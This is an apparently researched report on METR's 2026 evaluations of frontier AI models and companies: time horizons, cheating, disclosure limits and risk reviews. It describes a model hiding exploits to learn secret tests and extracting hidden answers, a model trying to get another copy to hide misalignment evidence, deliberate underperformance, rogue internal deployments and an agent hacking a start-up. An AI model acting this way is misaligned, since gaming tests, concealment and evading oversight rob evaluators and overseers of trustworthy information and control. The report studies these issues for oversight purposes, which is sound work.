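METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that decided its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

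| How METR counts runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

At 40 hours a week, 11.3 hours of work is about a day and a half, 71 hours is nearly two weeks, and 270 hours is almost seven weeks. The top of the widest interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years.

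A made-up example shows how the same runs can give such different time horizons. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task six times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and succeeds by cheating three times. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester drops those runs, and 83% if cheating counts as success. On a curve with a slope of 0.5 per doubling of task length, which is between the two slopes worked out in the last section, those rates correspond to horizons of about 6, 42 and 149 hours.

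METR's real calculation uses every task in the suite. But if a model solves most of the shorter tasks, the long ones largely determine where its curve crosses 50%. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and when METR dropped the runs in which the model cheated, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by contrast, counting cheating as success added only about an hour to the horizon.

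All three ways of counting runs in which the model cheated have flaws. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can make it look weaker than it is. Counting the run as a success credits the model with an ability it didn't show. Leaving the run out biases the sample, because the remaining runs come mostly from tasks where the model had no need or opportunity to cheat.

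The lowest figure is still useful to a company that wants finished work, because a program that only passes stolen tests is of little use to it. The figure is less useful for estimating danger, since a model might do better if it had to solve the task properly. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

METR also thinks the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A tester could forbid particular tricks and rerun the tasks. But the new score would be harder to compare with those of earlier models, which had different instructions, and the model might find a trick the new instructions don't forbid.

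### Why METR still placed the model below Critical

In 2025, METR had argued that a model with a time horizon below 20 hours could not cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. It could not use that argument for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the lowest of the three estimates had an interval that ran up to 40 hours and the other two were well over 20 hours.

METR therefore relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Based on both, it believed the model was not significantly better at software and research tasks than the best existing models, so it did not think GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research or meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

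This inference is reasonable because the Critical threshold is so high. If the best models of mid-2026 were far from fully automating research, a model of about the same strength was too. However, the trend is weak evidence about a model that might have departed from it, and the benchmark scores came from the company that wanted to release the model. METR's tests could have provided an independent check, but the cheating made their results hard to interpret.

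METR did not say whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the lower High threshold, so its conclusion does little to confirm OpenAI's decision that the model had not.

### Why METR found visible misbehaviour reassuring

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities more than its alignment, because METR thought limited ability was still the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control. But METR noticed that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR about incidents from the company's internal use. In some, the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misalignment. OpenAI also reported a higher rate of attempts to deceive people or get around restrictions.

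METR thought it was a good sign that these problems had been found, because it suggested OpenAI could also catch worse ones, such as a systematic pursuit of power. The model had misbehaved fairly openly, OpenAI's monitoring had detected the misbehavior, and OpenAI had shared what it found. METR also credited OpenAI with not training the model against its chain of thought, since such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions.

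Misbehaviour in tests can count in a model's favour, because a model that behaves well in every test may be safe or may have learned to avoid detection. METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, which showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch a careless model, but not whether it would catch a careful one.

METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. That awareness makes test results harder to interpret, because a model that knows it is being tested could behave well only during the test or do badly on purpose.

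Cheating can raise a model's score, and testers can often find it in the record of what the model did. Test awareness can lead a model to underperform on purpose, which lowers its score and may leave a record that looks just like an honest failure. Testers who find a lot of cheating therefore know the score is unreliable, but they learn less from finding no underperformance. METR concluded that traditional testing before release cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading a company's monitoring, because answering that question requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

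### OpenAI's approval of the text

METR worked under the same terms as in 2025, which included a non-disclosure agreement and a requirement that OpenAI approve the text. METR again says the review did not change the text's conclusions or tone.

OpenAI's legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information mattered more in 2026 than in 2025. METR had its own measurement of the model to draw on in 2025, but its 2026 measurement was unusable, so it relied partly on scores from OpenAI to reach its verdict. If those scores were not public, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing its main conclusion.

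METR again warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability", but called the exercise "an excellent step forward". It thought it reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive technical details, and saw value in trying out such evaluations without the extra friction of a formal oversight relationship. A company may well share more with a tester that cannot publish against its wishes. However, readers cannot tell whether the company approved a report because it was happy with the findings or would have approved it whatever they were.

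### The Mythos models

METR was running out of hard enough tasks even for models that did not cheat much. In the same month as its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) published a short evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish a limit.

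Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. In a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks", but wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic before it could be confident.

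By the time of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR was getting much more of that information. METR (2026) said on 1 September that its assessment rested mainly on what Anthropic told it and on background knowledge of earlier models and trends. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and the company's controls, and let METR interview a member of the Anthropic team that gathers information on AI research capability. METR supplemented this evidence with its own tests, which it ran over ten business days with the model's reasoning visible.

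A set of 212 scores gives a fuller picture than any suite METR could run in two weeks, and a company would struggle to mislead people with so many results. But outside testing is valuable largely because the tester does not have to trust the company, and an evaluator that works mainly from the company's results is more like a reviewer than a tester.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) named METR among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release. METR again had ten business days of API access, and its agreement with Anthropic was unpaid, according to METR (2026).

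METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model.

Tests of Opus 5.5 can help answer the first question, because a model that did badly at hard research tasks would be unlikely to transform Anthropic's work. The second question is about work that other models have already done, so the evidence is in Anthropic's records and no test of Opus 5.5 can answer it. METR returned to the second question that autumn with much closer access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of its most informative evidence at Anthropic's insistence.

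The five tasks METR gave Opus 5.5 included one with a clear score and one that required judgement:

- Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a constrained version of a public competition in which entrants try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Testers can measure the result with a clock.
- Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) tests conceptual reasoning with a dataset of arguments that carry ratings. The difficulty is in telling a good argument from one that only sounds good.

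METR had also used both tasks for Mythos 5.1, along with Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Doing well at the speedrun shows that a model can improve a training program once someone has set the goal. LMCA and Sunlight come closer to testing the judgement researchers need to choose what to work on and interpret their results.

Opus 5.5 did moderately well at another judgement task, designing new tests of AI. METR rated its work "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

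In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic rated the model's AI research capabilities as equal to or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1. It found the model "far from substituting" for its research staff and saw no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. Either substitution or such a doubling would meet Anthropic's capability threshold. Anthropic added that findings from external testing were "consistent with this determination".

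METR's findings support Anthropic's conclusion less than they may seem to, because METR's tests could not have shown that the conclusion was wrong. METR stated that its work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment. The doubling would be especially hard for METR to refute, because it depends on internal measurements of progress that a tester with ten days of API access cannot reproduce.

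Opus 5.5 was also not Anthropic's most capable model when it was released. On 23 September, the day after the launch, METR completed its observations on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judged that model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its strong performance on the NanoGPT task and what Anthropic said in the questionnaire and an interview. According to Anthropic's launch page, Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1, another of the company's models, on most work.

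METR could therefore answer no to its first question about Opus 5.5 simply because Anthropic's researchers already had something better. METR was uncertain about Mythos 5.2 but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. This assessment became public on 9 November, almost seven weeks after METR wrote down its observations.

Anthropic's control over the Opus 5.5 text differed from OpenAI's. METR drafted the text for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR could refuse to endorse a misleading text, but readers could not see what Anthropic had changed. Editing also gives a company more control than a check for secrets does, because the company could in principle soften a conclusion without removing any facts.

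### METR's November update

On 20 November, METR published a new assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in its original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks.

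The new tasks let METR measure longer horizons. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's January estimate was one doubling every 131 days, or about sevenfold growth a year.

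This is faster than one informed forecaster expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with roughly a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. By March, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she already considered these forecasts much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

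A working week is also twice the 20-hour limit METR used in November 2025. METR had argued only that models below that limit could not cause a catastrophe, so a model above it is not necessarily able to cause one. But METR can no longer use the limit to rule out the danger for the best models. It needs another reason to think they cannot automate AI research, and the judgement tasks provide one.

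METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. This task is real AI research, and METR's researchers are well placed to judge it because they design evaluations for a living. The finding is slightly at odds with the "borderline above the bar" rating for Opus 5.5, and Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. METR presumably set its bar lower than designing a test its staff would use. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

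Models can increasingly write the code that improves the next model, but they cannot yet design useful tests to measure the improvement. METR's testing may therefore fall further behind as development speeds up.

### Why measurement is getting harder

Tasks have to get longer as models improve, and long tasks take many hours of human work to calibrate. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours would require 3,600 hours of skilled work, nearly two years for one person. Testers therefore tend to estimate the times instead. Cotra pointed out that METR's old suite had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR had more often guessed the human times for the long ones. Because the suite was nearly saturated, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

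*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how uncertainty about the human times affects METR's time horizons. METR treats the average time of people who succeeded as if it were known exactly. Accounting for the uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours.

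The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all tasks in the same way changes every model's horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible exception, that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks look shorter than they are, and the horizon has grown faster than METR estimated.

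Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not always raise difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens comparisons with growth a few years ago more than comparisons among recent models, whose horizons are all well above half an hour.

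Open-ended tasks avoid some of these problems, but people have to grade them because no program can decide whether a research idea is good. Grading is slow, and graders may disagree. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. If a model moves from clearly below a standard to borderline above it, nobody can say how many doublings that represents or when the next step will come.

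### What tasks with checkable answers can show

Developers can most easily improve models on tasks that testers find easiest to mark. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards the model for correct answers, so the method works best on tasks where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to check. METR found in earlier research that models performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

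The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Kapoor thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that mechanically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks and leave out the mess of real work. Naam then compared forecasts based on such tests with data OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's use of AI. One reconstruction put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the figure for work inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google. Those ratios imply that the models could reliably do tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

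The comparison is indirect, partly because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than a horizon METR measured. Staff may also give models unusually hard or even impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. People inside a company also know its code, and such familiarity let METR's own maintainers work 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. If OpenAI measured its tasks in the time its own staff would need, that difference alone would reduce the gap from 133-fold to between 7-fold and 27-fold.

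Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant 133-fold gap is about seven doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months, real work would lag about two years behind the test results. Adjusted for the staff's knowledge of the code, the lag would be 10 to 17 months. In either case, the tests would be a reasonable early warning. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. If the gap keeps widening, test results will become a worse guide to when AI can do real research.

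Even so, clear-cut tasks such as debugging and making programs run faster are a large part of AI research. A model that did all of them could speed up research considerably, even if it never designed an evaluation that METR's staff liked.

Naam wants companies to compete in publishing such internal data and praised OpenAI for setting the standard. Anthropic had not released comparable figures. Naam called Anthropic's redaction of METR's autumn study irresponsible for a company that expected AI to double its pace of progress soon. Publishing these data would let outsiders compare test results with real work, though each company would still choose which employee tasks to count and how to judge the model's success.

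## METR's 2026 pilot inside four companies

Before testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR ran a pilot to get the internal evidence that tests of a single model lack. It assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and published the results on 19 May as the Frontier Risk Report. It mainly examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act against their developers. To do so, it also had to find out how good the agents were at research and engineering.

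The idea for the pilot grew out of METR's evaluation of GPT-5, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR planned to combine its findings on each company into an overview of the industry.

### How the exercise worked

Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also filled out a questionnaire with non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and oversaw them, and whether progress was speeding up. OpenAI later updated its answers for the test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

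METR added results from six benchmarks, four of them its own, and from eight open-ended challenges. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR also considered "noteworthy absences of evidence". For example, if agents could already run whole research projects alone, what the companies reported would probably show some trace of it.

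METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public facts from its report METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report using only those facts and public information. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* quotes METR as saying that the companies "had no editorial control". They received a draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to seek their approval. METR made minor edits in response, to correct details or add information. METR had less freedom in its tests of OpenAI's models before and after the pilot, when OpenAI had to approve the text.

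METR stated in the public report that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from such a statement whether the evaluator thinks the missing material matters. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. Several "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

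### What the companies still controlled

A company could leave the pilot at any point until it approved the release of its non-public information, and nobody would announce that it had taken part. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company started and withdrew. This option could also make the public report too reassuring, because a company where METR found serious problems would have had the most reason to leave.

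METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and let them have facts about themselves anonymised. This probably made it easier for four competitors to take part. But readers who can't tell whether a weakness exists at one company or all four don't know which company to press for a change.

METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected its choices. One reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR said it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. Many careful writers would cut such a claim. The option to exit silently is a bigger problem because it could have removed strong and relevant findings.

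METR stood by its conclusions but said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge the quality of the evaluator's work. Companies would also benefit, because social and legal obstacles make it hard for them to share details with competitors privately. In the pilot, however, each company decided which of its own non-public facts the others would see.

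### How capable the agents were

METR found that AI agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies. They could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided their progress was easy to check. These projects included rebuilding existing programs, finding security flaws and making code run faster. The agents were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement.

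The clearest example is MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI. An agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. Agents could do this for some programs that would take a person weeks to recreate. But the agent doesn't have to decide what to build, because the finished program already exists, while a researcher choosing the next experiment has nothing comparable to copy. Success on MirrorCode is therefore weak evidence of research taste.

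The companies described heavy internal use of AI. Google reported using AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code", and OpenAI described it as "now embedded in day-to-day R&D workflows", according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. These statements show that use was widespread but not how much time it saved, because AI assistance could mean accepting a few suggested lines a day or handing over whole projects.

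Secure AI Now adds that agents often had permissions similar to those of human employees, and that METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of the agents' actions. This weakens METR's November 2025 argument that the need to check code limits how much AI can speed up researchers, although the companies may still have reviewed most code in early 2026.

For a rough measure of acceleration, METR surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers between February and April. Backlist reports that, on average, they thought AI had made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. Such self-reports can be too high, as METR's 2025 trial with software developers showed. AI progress also does not necessarily speed up in proportion to each person's work.

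Cheating made the test scores harder to interpret. On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now, and METR presented its figure as a minimum. If a model appears to succeed at half of all 16-hour tasks, but 16% of those successes involved cheating, its success rate without cheating is 42%. On a curve with a slope of 0.5 per doubling, that lowers its time horizon from 16 hours to about 10. Cheating mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted it.

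On loss of control, METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

### The measurement of Claude Mythos Preview

The best public model METR had measured by the end of the pilot was Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. In March, METR also tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not yet announced. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The test took place during the pilot or shortly after it, but The Decoder does not link the test to the pilot.

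The interval spans about 2.7 doublings, or nearly a year of progress at METR's January estimate of one doubling every 131 days. The model could therefore have been slightly behind Opus 4.6 or far ahead of it.

The interval is so wide because only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Six attempts at each gave METR 30 runs, but these contain less information than 30 separate tasks would, because models often solve a given task every time or never. METR reports that GPT-5 did one or the other on about two thirds of the tasks close to its own horizon. A single long task that was unusually easy for an AI could therefore noticeably raise the estimate.

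METR thought its tasks could still show that a much more capable model was ahead of the public ones, but not by how much.

Others tried to estimate the horizon from different benchmarks. *Over eight months of progress in two* equated the model's rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index since Opus 4.6 with 2.86 doublings, which gives 12 × 2^2.86, or about 87 hours. In the discussion of *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a commenter cited a calculation that implied a 5.7-fold jump, to roughly 68 hours. That calculation relied on a score of 93.9% on a software benchmark that may stop distinguishing models well before 100%.

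Both figures are above the top of METR's interval. METR had tested an early version of the model, which may explain part of the difference. The conversions also assume that time horizons keep rising with other benchmark scores, an assumption that is least certain when a model departs from the trend. METR's figure is better evidence because it comes from the tasks themselves, but it leaves the model's ability very uncertain.

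### Why METR prefers regular assessments

METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. It added Mythos Preview to its public chart on 8 May, about a month after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. An assessor inside Anthropic in mid-March could have examined the model three weeks before the announcement. Tests tied to release also don't cover models that a company never releases.

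A company can also become riskier without building a new model. For example, it might let its existing agents start large training runs without asking anyone. The agents could then speed up research more and do more damage if something goes wrong, but no launch test would be due because no model is being launched. An assessment of the whole company can cover what the agents are permitted to do and how staff use them.

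This kind of assessment can also draw on experience from many models. For the pilot, METR collected 44 incidents, some from private company reports, in which agents overstepped their tasks, deceived their operators or both. A tester with two weeks' access to one new model would be unlikely to see most of them.

Another advantage is that no product launch depends on the result, so the evaluator can ask for more time if a problem comes to light late, as one did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

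For these reasons, METR considers periodically assessing a company "much more promising" for misalignment risk than assessing one model at its public release. It also said the breadth of evidence in the pilot let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed before.

But bad news from a tester before a launch could change the company's decision about releasing the model. An assessment on a fixed date has no such effect unless the company agrees beforehand to act on the findings. The company could also plan around a date it knows. If assessments took place every six months and the company began using a much stronger model the day after one, outsiders might not examine that model for half a year. A test at launch would come sooner if the company released the model within two months.

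Regular assessments would therefore work better if certain events also triggered an extra one. Anthropic's policy already requires the company to do an extra analysis when an internal model poses significantly greater risks. An outside evaluator would need a similar rule, and the company would have to tell the evaluator when such a model existed.

### What can happen between assessments

The pilot's findings describe the four companies as of mid-March. The table shows how much the time horizon of the best models would grow over different periods, using METR's January estimate of the doubling time and the shorter one from November.

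| Time since the assessment ended | Growth if the horizon doubles every 131 days | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days (publication of the report) | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| 6 months | 2.6× | 3.2× |
| 9 months | 4.3× | 5.7× |
| 1 year | 6.9× | 10× |

By the time the report was published, the best models might have been able to do tasks about one and a half times as long. Starting from 16-hour tasks, six months of growth gives tasks of 42 to 51 hours, which roughly matches the week-long tasks that GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, can finish. METR would have to repeat the assessment about every four months to keep growth between assessments below one doubling, and the pilot took three months from the start of the assessment to publication.

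METR expected its conclusion to become outdated quickly, and predicted that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months. Any such forecast also assumes that progress will not suddenly speed up. Cotra thinks it is hard to confidently limit the estimated risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI research by AI will suddenly make models much more capable. More frequent assessments would reduce this problem but could not remove it.

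Serious incidents occurred before METR could repeat the pilot. In July, an OpenAI agent hacked a technology start-up during testing, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). PBS News Hour's *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026) reported at the end of August that Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents with their own agents. METR investigated the OpenAI incident. It also kept testing individual models before release, with GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, so it has not replaced pre-release tests with regular assessments.

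METR had tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. By early December, it listed no second report on all four companies, though it had studied AI research acceleration at Anthropic alone that autumn. Staff time may be one obstacle. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement from within METR that describes the organisation as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request. A repeat would also need all four companies to agree again, and none has a public obligation to do so.

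## METR's reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

METR has reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its Risk Reports of February and August 2026. In such a review, the evaluator checks whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. METR had already tried this approach on sabotage risk. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of an argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to commit serious sabotage.

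### Anthropic's case in February

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has only five pages on automated research, although the company considered it the threat most likely to transform the world. Anthropic worried that one country might gain a decisive lead in technology, that models with dangerous goals might control new technology, and that AI progress might become fast enough to bring on many other risks at once.

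Anthropic's short argument was that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not "at (or very close to) the point" of fully automating research. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was very low and offered five pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark | Solved 21.24 on average |
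| Internal tests on improving machine learning code and training small models | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Internal tests based on scaled-down Anthropic research projects | 0.613, just above the 0.6 needed to rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | No one thought the model met the threshold |
| Pace of improvement from model to model | Roughly steady for a year, with "low confidence" |

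The model had nearly saturated one set of internal tests and scored above the threshold for ruling out the capability on the other, so the assessment relied mostly on the survey.

Anthropic asked its staff whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, if engineers improved its scaffolding and tools. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of AI, so Anthropic also included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Some of the respondents' experience was with versions of Opus 4.6 before the final one.

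Anthropic summarised the answers: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Staff said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

### METR's objections

METR began its review on 6 March. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, details of how it had followed up on the answers, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of progress. METR published its review in May, concluding, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

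The survey's answer options were too coarse. The most sceptical was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 1%. Anthropic could have published the same sentence if all 16 people had put it at 40%, but a 40% chance that a model can replace entry-level researchers would hardly justify calling the risk very low.

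Five of the 16 had chosen a different answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five by direct message and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with the other 11. People can misread a question in either direction, so checking just the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of these conversations.

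One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say.

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the safety level at stake, and its introduction told staff that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems and the small sample minor.

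METR's more serious objection was that Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, when AI could dramatically speed up progress without doing that. For example, a model might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people choose the direction. That would not meet Anthropic's standard for full automation, but it could still cause the dangers Anthropic had described. Anthropic had recognised this possibility, since its recommendations to the industry, quoted at the end of the same five pages, cover models that "otherwise dramatically accelerate" research, but it left the possibility out of its argument.

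METR judged the main claims separately:

| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to full automation of research | Significant issues | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
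| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its reports will have to be more comprehensive | Sufficient | Yes |

### Why METR agreed with the conclusion

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the February evidence. It was persuaded by its own measurement of the model's time horizon, early results on MirrorCode, the test of rebuilding programs, and the fact that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic's private data on internal use, its capabilities index and examples of the model's mistakes also supported the very low rating, but METR did not think they were enough without the outside evidence.

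This is a sensible way to assess Opus 4.6, but it could not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model. Most of the reassuring evidence came from the months after release, when any harm would already have been under way. The method also doesn't work for a model used only inside the company, because the public has no experience with it. METR limited its conclusion to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and Anthropic had already announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, by the time the review came out.

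METR wrote two versions of the review and sent both to Anthropic on 27 April. One covered the report as it stood. The other allowed for two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would say that one respondent had never given a direct answer, and would add the word "modest" before the scaffolding improvements, to match the question staff had seen. METR published both versions and recommended the original, so readers could still see the mistakes.

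The expected corrections concerned the survey's summary, not its design. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents give any percentage. It also asked Anthropic to report evidence that might change earlier, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and research spending, and to argue explicitly that AI research would become dangerous before other fields did, though METR thought this was probably true.

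### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

METR distrusted the survey partly because of its own experiments. In early 2025, it ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but AI actually increased it by 19%.

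A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 with it, and the developer would have estimated 80. This error is easy to make because someone who does a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Staff at an AI company have the same problem, and Anthropic's question to its staff was harder still because they had to judge what a model might do after three months of improvements that nobody had yet made.

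The trial measured a 19% slowdown with models from early 2025, which is weak evidence about current ones. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and found signs that they sped developers up, but the method had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they didn't want to do that work without AI. For example, AI might halve the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and make no difference to the rest. If the developer withheld those five, the trial would show no effect, although AI would save a quarter of the total time. Many developers had also begun running several agents at once, so the time between starting and finishing a task no longer showed how much work it took.

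This leaves researchers with surveys, which probably err in the other direction. METR's survey of 349 technical workers, described by Backlist, is less affected by chance than Anthropic's survey of 16. But if most people overestimate how much AI helps them, a larger sample doesn't correct the error. METR also asked about the value of people's work, which differs from speed because a developer could use AI to do more work of little importance.

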